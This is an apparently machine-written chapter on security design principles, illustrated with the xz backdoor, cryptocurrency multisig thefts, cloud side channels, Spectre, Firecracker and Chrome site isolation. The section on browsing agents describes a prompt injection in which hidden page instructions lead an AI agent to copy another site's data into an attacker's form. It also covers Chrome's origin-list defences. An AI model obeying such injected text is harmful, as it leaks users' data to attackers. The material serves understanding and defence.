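A user types a password and a texted code into the same page, so a fake page that relays them to the real site captures both, even though one was in the user's memory and the other arrived by phone. In terms of the formula, the password and code have a shared cause in the web page, while the passkey has one in the device. Criminals can put up a fake page for thousands of people at once, but they have to steal or infect devices individually. So a passkey is safer for most people, even though it separates the keys less. An administrator who can shut down a company may also need a second person's approval.

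### A second maintainer at xz

The compression program xz is part of most Linux systems, and a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it alone for years. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, several accounts harassed him in 2022 for responding too slowly to other people's contributions. Many people now think the accounts were fakes created to make him accept help.

The help came from someone calling himself Jia Tan, who had sent useful contributions since late 2021 and eventually became co-maintainer. The Intercept (2024) reported that he could then add code without anyone's approval. In early 2024 he released versions containing a backdoor that would have let him run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took half a second too long. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the attack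 became public on 29 March, before the altered versions had reached many systems outside test releases.

The project had two maintainers but no separation of privilege, because either could publish a release alone. If each had a 0.01 probability of being dishonest, the chance that at least one was dishonest would be 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Adding the second maintainer therefore roughly doubled the risk of a dishonest release. Requiring both to approve each release would have cut that risk to 0.0001, the chance that both were dishonest.

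Such a rule would not necessarily have saved xz. Collin had too little time to examine everything, and hardly anyone else knew the code well, since he and Tan had made 96 per cent of changes to the program, according to a University of Calgary course page. Tan also put part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read. Whoever invented the accounts that harassed Collin could also have invented a reviewer, because maintainers may not know whether two approving accounts belong to different people.

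### Three signers and one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its reserves in a wallet that released money only after at least three authorised employees had signed. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer, and thieves took more than $1.4 billion. The FBI blamed the North Korean government's hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

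Bybit's staff proposed and approved transfers on a web page run by another company, Safe. The thieves attacked that page instead of stealing the signers' keys. Earlier that month, they had tricked one of Safe's developers and taken over his computer. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they copied session tokens from the computer, which let them into Safe's cloud account without passing its multi-factor authentication. They then changed the page's code.

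Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered page did. It worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the page saved the details, sent a different transaction to his wallet for signing, and restored the original details. His colleagues therefore probably saw the transfer they expected. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one written by the thieves.

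The signers' own wallets could have provided an independent check, but they showed long strings of digits that few people could interpret. One value was 1 instead of the usual 0, so the transaction would run external code with control over Bybit's wallet. Even a careful signer might have accepted this, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. None of the signers could reliably recognise an incorrect transaction, so Bybit did not have two-person control by NIST's definition, and a fourth signer using the same page would have added almost no protection.

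Rivas and colleagues suggested a simpler wallet that could only transfer money, so that its requests would be readable. They also suggested a separate service to check every transaction against fixed rules. This service would act as a real second key, provided it did not get its information from the same web page.

In April 2026 thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform (Garcia, 2026). Changes to Drift's controls needed signatures from any two of its five security council members. This rule lets the council act when some members are ill or lose their keys, but it also lets an attacker choose the two who are easiest to deceive. If each member independently has a 0.01 probability of being deceived, the probability that at least two are deceived is about 0.001, ten times the probability that two particular members both are.

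According to BlockSec (2026), the attacker got two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, probably without understanding them. Signed transactions on the Solana network normally expire after a minute or two, but these used an option that kept them valid indefinitely. The attacker could therefore collect the signatures separately and wait until both were ready.

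## Least common mechanism in shared hardware and clouds

Bybit's three signers had separate keys but relied on the same web page, so the thieves needed to alter only that page. The principle of least common mechanism is to keep such shared parts to a minimum, because they may leak information between users and have to satisfy every user. If a hospital and a hobbyist share a computer, for example, the barrier between them has to be secure enough for the hospital.

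If *n* customers, or tenants, share one component, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere. Ten tenants make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The danger to each tenant grows more slowly, because each has only *n* − 1 neighbours. If one customer in a thousand is an attacker, a tenant has a 0.9 per cent chance of sharing with at least one attacker when there are ten tenants, and a 9.4 per cent chance when there are a hundred.

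### The confinement problem

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that virtual machines on one computer do not detect each other, "except that each runs more slowly than usual". Butler Lampson had already shown that a program could send messages to another by varying how much it slowed the other down.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a company that uses a hired program to calculate its taxes. The customer wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Ordinary access controls can stop the program from writing to its owner's files, but the paper lists less obvious routes. The program could encode a few bits in the bill, which its owner has to see. It could also hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0. An accomplice could then learn each bit by trying to open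 the same file and seeing whether the system refuses, without reading the file's contents.

The program could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while the accomplice measured how fast the system ran. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information at all, though later writers also use the term for the file trick. Other users' work makes the signal noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through as long as the program had any effect on the system's speed.

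Forbidding the program to call any other program would close these channels, but the program could then do little useful work. Lampson suggested that the supervisor could make the program's use of the machine follow a pattern chosen by the customer, by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. He warned that this might waste a lot of computing resources, and that limiting how fast a covert channel could leak would waste less. Steven Lipner studied the problem in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that designers could close channels that use stored data with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

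### From personal computers back to shared ones

Cheap computers made the problem look much less important. Through the 1980s, users who distrusted each other had shared machines because separate ones cost too much. Once prices fell, sharing became more expensive than using separate machines. Two companies with their own servers may share a network, but neither can measure the other's use of a processor. Smith counted least common mechanism among the principles still thriving in 2012, though he thought people followed it "by default, not intention".

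By then the trend had begun to reverse. In August 2006 Amazon launched the Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out virtual machines by the hour. Customers no longer had to buy enough servers for their busiest day and leave them idle for the rest of the year. But anyone with a credit card could rent a virtual machine, and it could run on the same processor as a stranger's.

### Finding a neighbour on Amazon's cloud

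An attacker who wanted to spy on a particular company first had to get a virtual machine onto the same server as the company's. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009) that this was cheap. They rented machines of every type in every American zone of EC2 and found that each type and zone had its own range of internal network addresses. They could therefore use a target's address to work out which type of machine to rent and in which zone. Each server had a privileged virtual machine that handled network traffic for everyone on it, so they checked whether they shared a server with the target by comparing the address of their own privileged machine with that of the target's.

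The researchers first rented machines repeatedly, relying on chance to place them on the same physical servers as their targets. Over 18 days, 1,785 attempts placed them beside 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4 per cent. But Amazon tended to put machines launched at about the same time on the same physical server. When the researchers launched 20 machines within about five minutes of a target's launch, at least one landed beside it in 12 of 30 trials. At 10 cents an hour for each machine, an attempt cost about $2. An attacker can also prompt a launch by sending a target traffic, because many companies' systems automatically add machines when traffic rises.

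In those 30 trials, the researchers targeted their own virtual machines. They also succeeded in sharing physical machines with demonstration servers run by two commercial companies, although a second attempt on one of these servers failed, perhaps because the physical machine was full.

Once Ristenpart and colleagues had a virtual machine on the same physical server as a target, they could tell how busy the target was. On EC2, their measurements rose clearly as they increased traffic to their own test website from 0 to 200 requests a minute, so a company might be able to estimate how many visitors a competitor was getting. On a similar system in their laboratory, they detected when someone using the neighbouring virtual machine pressed a key, missing 5 per cent of keystrokes. Earlier research had shown that the times between keystrokes help an attacker guess passwords. They did not steal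 any encryption keys.

### How a cache gives information away

These measurements relied on the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The attacker's program goes through three steps:

1. It fills much of the cache by reading a large block of its own data.
2. It waits until the hypervisor gives another virtual machine a turn on the processor.
3. It reads its block again and times this. If the neighbour used a lot of memory, the neighbour's data pushed some of the block out of the cache, so the second reading takes longer.

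The attacker reads only its own data, so the hypervisor's checks work correctly throughout. This is a side channel because the victim reveals the information unknowingly, whereas the sender in a covert channel cooperates. By timing parts of the cache separately, an attacker may also learn which memory addresses a victim's encryption program uses, and in some programs those addresses depend on the secret key.

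Two of the researchers' programs on EC2 could also use the cache as a covert channel, sending about 0.2 bits a second. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take over a year to send, but a 128-bit encryption key would take under 11 minutes. Lampson's less demanding remedy of limiting a channel's speed can therefore protect a database while leaving its encryption key exposed.

In 2012 Ristenpart and three others went further and recovered a private key from a neighbouring virtual machine in a laboratory test. In 2024 Zirui Neil Zhao and colleagues ran a deliberately vulnerable encryption program on Google's public cloud and attacked it, typically recovering about four-fifths of the secret bits they targeted.

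In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that break the isolation processors are specified to provide. To save time, processors start on instructions before determining whether the program needs them or is allowed to run them, and discard the results if not. But discarding the results does not undo changes to the cache. In Meltdown, a program tries to read a forbidden byte and use its value to choose one of 256 places in its own memory. The processor blocks the read, but only after loading the chosen place into the cache. The program then times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest is the one in the cache, which reveals the byte. A proof about software cannot rule this out. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a new verified component that keeps virtual machines apart, and says the component's proofs assume that the hardware is correct.

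### Keeping the tenants apart

Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs, called functions, on demand. At first it gave each customer a separate virtual machine and used Linux containers to isolate that customer's functions from one another. Containers start quickly but share one Linux kernel. Ordinary virtual machines each have their own kernel, but they took seconds to start and used too much memory for such small programs.

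*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) described Amazon's solution, a program that runs each function in its own very small virtual machine. The program had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the usual program for this job. It left out most of the devices that QEMU imitates, so it could not run Windows without major changes. Each virtual machine started in under 125 milliseconds and needed about 3 MB of memory beyond what its function used, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU.

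The smallest functions use 128 MB, so about 8,000 of them would fill a server with a terabyte of memory. Firecracker would add about 24 GB of overhead, whereas QEMU would double the total memory needed. Without Firecracker's low overhead, Amazon could hardly have given each function its own kernel.

The separation reduced performance. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker completed around 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000. Amazon also switched off hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at once, because it makes side channels easier to exploit. The separation is also incomplete, since Firecracker's virtual machines still share the host's Linux kernel, which schedules them and handles their disk requests.

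Amazon moved software that EC2 customers share onto separate hardware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, cards with their own processors handle networking and storage, leaving a small hypervisor that has no network software or file system. Customers' network and disk traffic no longer passes through hypervisor software on the processor they share. But tenants on the same server still share the cards, and Amazon had to design its own chips, which few smaller companies could afford.

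Amazon also gives each customer separate cores on most types of EC2 machine for as long as the machine stays on the same server, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. Except on an older type called A1, customers never share the two levels of cache closest to a core at the same time, though some share the larger third level. A core that one customer leaves idle cannot serve anyone else, so Amazon also offers cheaper machines that take turns on a core, and clears the previous customer's traces at each switch. This account comes from Amazon itself, on a page that also advises customers to rely on its expertise.

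Encrypted virtual machines address a different worry, that the hypervisor or the cloud company's staff might read a customer's data. Processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt each virtual machine's memory with its own key and give the customer a signed statement of what is running. The customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead. Encryption does not stop timing attacks on the cache, because the data there is unencrypted.

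### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers keep finding leaks in the hardware that tenants share. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) reported four new ones. The most serious let one virtual machine on certain AMD processors infer any bit of another's memory that the victim had recently used. AMD released updates that July. The same tests reproduced six known flaws in earlier patches, so even a fully updated machine might not be safe.

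Software can create a similar leak. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, so if a shared file loads unusually quickly, a tenant can tell that somebody else has just read it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured this effect between containers and between virtual machines. The barriers between tenants weakened the signal, but it disappeared only when the tenants shared no files stored on the host. The study did not include a complete attack. Its finding supports Agache and colleagues' advice not to share files between Firecracker virtual machines, even though separate copies use more memory.

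Graphics processors, which run most AI models, have become another shared component. In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack in which a program reads parts of an Nvidia card's memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. One changed bit cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Error correction blocks the attack but can slow AI models on that card by up to 10 per cent.

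Researchers have also defeated encrypted memory. In October 2025 they announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record data passing between a processor and its memory. The processors encrypted the same data at the same address identically every time, and the researchers used the repetitions to recover secret keys, including those that Intel processors use to sign attestations. The attack requires installing the device inside the server, which another tenant could not do but a dishonest employee of the cloud company could. Protecting customers from such employees is a main purpose of encrypted virtual machines.

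### One service that stopped thousands

A shared mechanism can also fail for everyone at once. Amazon divides each region of its cloud into zones with separate power and networks, so that customers can survive the loss of one. On 19 and 20 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB failed in Amazon's largest region, in Virginia. The separate zones did not protect customers there because they all used the same DynamoDB service.

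According to Amazon, several copies of a program kept DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's address book, up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the current one, but was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, a second copy installed an even newer list, which the first copy then replaced with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses. This was another gap between a check and its use, like the file-deletion flaw in Saltzer's notes.

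Amazon restored the addresses in under three hours. But the system that launches EC2 machines also depended on DynamoDB, and its backlog had grown so large that it could not clear it without manual intervention. Some services were not back to normal until the following afternoon. The outage affected Snapchat, Signal and several British banks, among others.

A company can protect itself by running a second copy of its service in another region, but it then pays for machines it may rarely need. Avoiding that expense was one reason to rent from a cloud.

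### Why strangers make the best neighbours

Cloud companies save money by sharing hardware because customers are rarely all busy at once. Suppose *n* tenants each need one unit of computing power on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and their needs vary independently. To meet everyone's needs 99.99 per cent of the time, the company must provide about 1 + 3.7/√*n* units per tenant.

| Tenants sharing | Pairs that might interfere | Units needed per tenant |
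|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1.1 |

Going from 10 tenants to 100 saves 37 per cent of the hardware. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves a further 19 per cent, while the number of pairs of tenants grows another hundredfold. Adding more tenants therefore brings smaller savings and a greater security risk.

The savings also depend on the tenants being unrelated. Agache and colleagues note that programs from one company, and to some extent from one industry, tend to be busy at the same times and so behave like a single tenant. Sharing hardware therefore saves the least when a customer's neighbours are its own programs, which are the safest, and the most when they are strangers it has no reason to trust.

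Cache attacks fall well within the original meaning of least common mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about "every shared mechanism", although their example was a function that each user had their own copy of and could replace if they distrusted it, and nobody can replace the cache in a rented server. Lampson had already described leaks through a system's speed two years earlier. Firecracker follows the original advice by giving each function its own kernel in place of a shared one.

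Applying least common mechanism to outages such as the DynamoDB one extends the principle beyond its original scope. Saltzer and Schroeder counted a loss of service as a security violation only when an intruder caused it, and treated accidental failures as a separate subject, reliability. The reasoning is similar, though, because a mistake in a shared mechanism affects everyone who depends on it.

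Ristenpart and colleagues doubted that anyone could find and close every side channel, and recommended letting customers pay for servers they share with nobody else. They calculated that this need waste at most one server per customer for each type of machine. Amazon now sells this option as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts, so customers can decide whether the isolation is worth the extra cost.

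## Site isolation in web browsers

A web browser runs programs from many strangers on one person's computer. A news page may contain programs from the newspaper and several advertisers, who have no reason to trust one another. *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes how the browser changed from a viewer of documents into an "operating system for programs".

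### The same-origin rule

Browsers control access through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as HTTPS), a host name and a port number. A program from one origin may not read or change another origin's pages or stored data unless the other origin allows it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The malicious site cannot read the bank's page or cookies, even if it loads the bank in a frame (a page displayed inside another page).

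In the 1975 paper's terms, the principal in a browser is the origin. On Multics, every program that Jones ran had Jones's rights. In a browser, a bank's program and a malicious one can both run on Jones's computer but have different rights.

The rule has a large exception. A page may use images, scripts and style sheets from other origins, and much of the web depends on this.

### Two parts instead of one

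From Mosaic in 1993 until 2008, most browsers ran everything in one process, so the code that enforced the same-origin rule shared memory with the pages it was supposed to keep apart. An attacker who exploited a memory flaw in a component such as the image decoder could take over the whole process, read every site's cookies and often open the user's files. In *Browser Security*, Reis, Barth and Pizano wrote that the browser's "large and complex trusted computing base" made it an appealing target.

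Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a different design, which Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, described. It has two main parts:

- The **renderer** interprets pages, runs their JavaScript and decodes their images. It contained about a million lines of code.
- The **browser process**, which they called the browser kernel, looks after cookies, passwords, files, windows and the network. It had about 700,000 lines.

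The renderer runs in a sandbox that removes nearly all its rights on the computer, so it has to request anything outside its own memory from the browser process. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained that perfect code was almost impossible in such a large project, so the developers wanted to limit what an attacker could do with a flaw. The browser process even sends a site's small icon to a renderer for decoding and gets back plain pixels, in case the icon contains an attack.

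When a user uploads a file, the browser process displays the list of files and records which one the user picks. The renderer may then upload that file but no other. As with Android's photo picker, the user grants access by choosing the file.

The design was meant to stop a malicious page from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed in other programs, or stealing files. It was not meant to stop an attacker who had taken over a renderer from stealing other websites' data. Only the renderer enforced the same-origin rule, which kept the browser process's checks simple and avoided breaking existing sites.

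Barth and colleagues tested the design against 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the previous year. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any code. Chromium's sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54, or 70 per cent. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. Further sandboxing would not have prevented 8 of those 11, which came from passing badly checked requests to the operating system. Like the later study of Linux flaws and microkernels, the test covers only known flaws.

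A flaw the developers found before the first release shows the boundary. A malicious XML document could make the renderer request any address. The browser process refused requests for the user's files but fetched pages from other websites, which the attacker could then read.

### A bank inside a hostile page

Site isolation closes most of that gap by giving each website its own renderer. Suppose Jones is logged in to his bank and opens a hostile page that contains the bank in a frame. In the 2008 design, both ended up in the same renderer. With site isolation, the browser handles them as follows:

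1. **It assigns a process to each site.** The browser process works out the site from each page's address and locks a renderer to it. A renderer locked to the hostile site can never load the bank's pages.
2. **It moves the frame.** The bank's frame runs in the bank's renderer. The hostile page's renderer has only a placeholder, through which it can send the frame messages but not read it. A separate process combines the two pictures on the screen, so neither renderer receives the other's pixels.
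3. **It blocks cross-site data.** The hostile page may request Jones's account data while claiming to want an image. The data would not display as an image, but it would reach the renderer's memory. Network code outside the renderer therefore discards the response if it recognises a web page or a data file in one of two common formats, JSON and XML.
4. **It checks what each renderer asks for.** If the attacker has taken over the hostile page's renderer, he can make it claim to be the bank and ask for the bank's cookies. The browser process consults its own record of the lock, refuses, and can shut the renderer down.

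The last step makes the browser process a reference monitor for websites, because the attacker cannot alter the check from inside the renderer.

A site is broader than an origin. `accounts.bank.example` and `www.bank.example` are two origins but one site, so they may share a renderer. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) explained in *Site Isolation* that separating every origin would have broken pages that used an old feature to merge related origins, which made up as many as 13.4 per cent of page loads.

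Chrome also weakened the third step for compatibility. Many servers label their files wrongly, and blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 per cent of responses. Chrome therefore also checks the start of each file and blocks it only if the contents match the label, which reduces the share of responses blocked to under 1 per cent. Reis and colleagues acknowledged that this was a "default-allow" policy, the opposite of a fail-safe default. Images, scripts and video from other sites still reach the renderer.

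### What it cost and what it stopped

The work took five years. About 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. By 2019 site isolation covered every website for all Chrome users on desktop and laptop computers.

In October 2018 Google compared equal groups of Windows users with and without it for two weeks:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers running, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
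| Renderers running, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9 to 13 per cent, much less than the number of renderers rose, because each renderer did less work and tabs showing the same site could share one. The increase for a single page could be much larger; in a laboratory test, one page that needed ten renderers took 89 per cent more memory. Chrome hid most of the delay from starting a new process by starting it while waiting for the network. The delay was easier to notice when users went back to an earlier page, because that often needs no network.

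Site isolation mitigates flaws that let one site read another's pages. Reis and colleagues counted 94 such flaws reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before site isolation launched and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have switched to looking for more valuable flaws.

### Why 2018 made it urgent

Google had planned site isolation as a defence against flaws in the renderer. Spectre, discovered later, let JavaScript on a web page read other data in the same process without exploiting any mistake in the browser, so browser makers could not stop it by fixing bugs in their code.

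Browser developers first tried to make Spectre attacks harder. They made the clocks available to web pages less precise, which made it harder to time the cache, but attackers could build their own clocks or amplify the timing differences. They also changed how browsers compiled JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15 per cent and still missed some forms of the attack. Site isolation does not stop a malicious page from reading memory in its own process, but it moves other sites' data out of that process. With it in place, Chrome's developers restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes.

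According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 was the first version to isolate all sites by default on desktop. Google released it in May 2018, less than five months after researchers disclosed Spectre. Google is unlikely to have built the system from scratch in that time. Site isolation protects one process from another only as well as the operating system and processor allow, so leaks across processes need their own fixes.

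### Other browsers and small phones

Mozilla began Project Fission, its version of site isolation, in April 2018 and started rolling it out to desktop Firefox users in May 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021). Before that, Firefox loaded web pages in up to eight processes, and different sites could share a process.

In *Fission goes live on Android*, a Mozilla employee posting as owlish explained that Firefox for Android had the new architecture but that site isolation itself was off in the standard release. Yet the forum post *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026) quotes release notes for Firefox 147 in which Mozilla promised the same safeguards as on desktops. Users could turn on an experiment that isolated only "high value" sites. In September 2026 one tester found several sites still sharing a process, and the employee replied that this was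 expected. Mozilla's goal is to make isolation the default.

Safari's engine, WebKit, is further behind. WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes a plan to separate sites, fix what that breaks and then recover the lost speed. In January 2025 the developers were still fixing what had broken. rupin (2026), *[Site Isolation] Disallow turning on shared process for site isolation* shows that in May 2026 isolation was still a setting that could be off.

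Chrome also protects phones less than desktops. On iPhones it uses WebKit, so it cannot isolate sites. On Android phones with at least about 2 GB of memory, it isolates mainly sites where people log in, and on Android phones with less memory it isolates none. People with the cheapest phones therefore get the least protection, although they need it just as much for their bank accounts.

### How attackers got around it

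In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Nasko Oskov, one of the designers, listed recently fixed bypasses in features including payments, offline storage and WebSockets, which keep a connection to a server open. Another bypass came from a mistake in handling some blob URLs, which are temporary addresses for data a page has created. The mistake let an attacker's page into the same renderer as its victim.

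According to Reis and colleagues, such bypasses exploit mistakes in how the browser process assigns renderers or checks their requests. Each feature may give a renderer another way to reach a site's data, so programmers have to add the right check to each feature, as they did with the hooks in Linux. They even had to redesign searching for a word on a page, because the page's frames might now be in different processes and the search must not reveal to a renderer whether another site's frame contains the word.

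Other attacks exploit what the checks do not cover. After the launch, the Chrome team saw 14 flaws that exposed images or media from other sites and 5 that involved timing differences visible between processes.

### Agents that read every site

A browsing agent has to work across sites, for example by reading a recipe on one and ordering the ingredients on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed how a hostile page can exploit this. The page contains a frame from another site and hidden instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter the summary in a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the frame and fills in the form, which sends the contents to the attacker.

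The renderers stay separate, but the agent carries the data between them. It is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it uses the user's access on the attacker's behalf. The same-origin rule is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, in which a model treats text on a page as instructions.

The researchers tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. The attack worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met its other conditions, but an attacker would still have needed a successful prompt injection. The attack also requires the framed site to allow other sites to frame it and to have fairly permissive cookie settings. A malicious advertisement could avoid the framing requirement by attacking the page around it. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made them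 safer but less useful.

Google had already published a defence in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warned that a compromised agent with unlimited access would be "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Chrome's design gives each task two lists of origins. The agent may only read from origins on the first list, but it may also click and type on those on the second. For the shopping task, the recipe site would be on the first list and the grocer on the second. The browser does not show the model any frame from an origin on neither list.

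A separate gating function, which receives no web content, decides which origins a task needs. Before the agent visits a new origin, a second AI model checks whether the visit is relevant. The policy therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, although ordinary code can enforce the resulting lists. For banking and medical sites, Chrome also checks a fixed list and asks the user first.

The lists limit where stolen data can go, but they do not stop leaks between origins that the task needs to use. If someone asks the agent to order whatever a friend suggested by email, a malicious review on the shop's page could still contain instructions for the agent to copy other emails into the order form. Google's first version was also simpler than the design and tracked only the origins where the agent could act. That may be why Chrome still met the conditions for Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack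 a few weeks later.

### Which principles the designers used

Most parts of the design serve one of the 1975 principles, though usually with an exception:

| Part of the browser | Principle | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed renderer | Least privilege | In 2008 plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. |
| One renderer per site | Least common mechanism | All sites still share the browser process. |
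| Checks on renderers' requests | Complete mediation | In 2019 Chrome still left some limits on untrusted frames to the renderer. |
| Blocking of cross-site data | Fail-safe defaults | When in doubt, the browser lets the data through. |
| File picker | Psychological acceptability | In 2008 permission to upload a file covered every site in the renderer. |
| Small set of trusted functions | Economy of mechanism | At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would have needed 3,500 hours to read the 2008 browser process. |

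Neither the 2008 paper nor the 2019 one lists Saltzer and Schroeder among its references. Barth and colleagues instead compared their design to the way OpenSSH separates its privileged code, and took the idea for the file picker from DarpaBrowser, an experimental browser based on capabilities. They also wrote that the browser process must not give the renderer "more privileges than are necessary", which is least privilege in almost the original words. The designers also called websites "principals". They had probably learned the principles from later systems and from the field's shared vocabulary.

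## Least privilege on servers, phones, clouds and AI agents

Browser designers could take away nearly all of a renderer's rights because they knew its job was to turn web pages into pictures. Applying least privilege always requires knowing what a program is supposed to do, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has too much access.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

Engineers usually look for excess access by comparing the permissions a program holds with the ones it uses. If a program holds *G* permissions and uses *U* of them over some period, then *G* − *U* are unused, and the unused share is 1 − *U*/*G*.

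Suppose a shop's program copies new orders into the accounts every night. The shop keeps its files in 50 folders, and an administrator in a hurry lets the program list, read, write and delete files in all of them, which gives it 4 × 50 = 200 permissions. Over 90 days, the program uses only three of these, to list and read files in the orders folder and write files to the accounts folder. The other 98.5 per cent are unused, but an attacker who takes over the program can use all 200, including the ones for reading and deleting the payroll.

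If the administrator now removed the 197 unused permissions, the program would fail the next time it deleted old orders, a yearly task that needs a fourth permission. Records of use are only evidence of what the job is, and they can also include too much. If someone misused the program during those 90 days, the records include access it should never have had.

### Splitting OpenSSH in two

OpenSSH lets people log in to other computers over a network. Its server needs root privileges for a few tasks, such as checking passwords and starting programs as any user. Like many set-user-ID programs on early Unix, the server once ran entirely as root, including the code that interprets messages from people who have not yet logged in.

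Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described in 2003 how they had divided the server:

1. A privileged process, called the monitor, starts an unprivileged process for each connection.
2. The unprivileged process handles the network traffic. It runs under an account with almost no rights and can see only an empty directory.
3. When it needs something privileged, such as a password check, it asks the monitor. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and only at the stage of the login where they make sense.
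4. After a successful login, a new process takes over with the rights of the person who logged in.

About two-thirds of the code then ran without special privileges. The developers had already relied on this design in June 2002, when they learned of a serious flaw in the login code. Before publishing the details, they urged administrators to install a version with the split turned on. An attacker could still exploit the flaw in that version, but would gain control only of the unprivileged process.

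The split was possible because a published protocol defines each stage of a login, so the programmers could work out in advance every request the monitor would need to accept.

### One identity per app

A Unix user ID normally stands for a person, so every program that person runs can read all of their files. Phones needed stricter limits, because their owners install apps from companies they know nothing about. On the first iPhone, in 2007, even the web browser ran as root, and researchers soon used a flaw in the browser to take over the phone. When Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, it confined each app to its own folder.

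Google announced Android in November 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, so the kernel's permission checks, built to protect users of a shared computer from one another, also isolate the apps on one person's phone. An app must declare a permission to access further resources, such as the contacts list.

An app's code is fixed, so an outsider can work out which permissions it is able to use. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues did this in 2011 for 940 Android apps. They tested Android to find which permissions its functions required, then searched each app for calls to those functions. About a third of the apps requested at least one permission they could not use, and more than half of those requested only one too many. The developers had probably been guessing, because Android's documentation gave the permissions for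 78 functions, while the researchers found 1,259 that required one.

This method checks whether an app's code uses its permissions, not whether its purpose requires them. It would not flag the contacts permission of a torch app that uploaded its owner's contacts to an advertiser. People have to judge whether a torch app needs contacts, but most Android users in Felt's later survey paid no attention to permissions.

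### Roles and policies in the cloud

In a cloud, both people and programs hold permissions. On Amazon's cloud, a policy is a document that lists permitted actions and the objects they apply to. An administrator attaches policies to a role, and a program that takes on the role receives temporary keys with those permissions. A shop's program would need a policy with only a few entries. But Amazon offers thousands of actions, and typing an asterisk, which means "all", is much quicker than finding the right entries. Nobody complains about the extra permissions, because the program works.

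In 2019, an attacker tricked a misconfigured firewall server at the bank Capital One into giving up the temporary keys for its role in the bank's Amazon cloud account. The role let her list more than 700 storage buckets and copy files from them, and she took data on about 106 million people, mostly from credit card applications. The firewall did not need permission to read those applications. Nor did it need permission to list buckets, which, according to the criminal complaint, the role did not do in the ordinary course of business. With a narrower role, the attacker would still have obtained the keys, but she could have done very little with them.

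Microsoft reported in 2024 that people and programs had used only 2 per cent of the cloud permissions granted to them the year before. Sysdig, a security company, reported almost the same figure. Both companies sell tools that find unused permissions. A single careless grant can also produce a figure this low, as in the shop example, where one left 98.5 per cent of permissions unused. The figures are good evidence that broad grants are common, but they do not show how many of the unused permissions are dangerous or how many a program will need next year.

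### When the job arrives in a sentence

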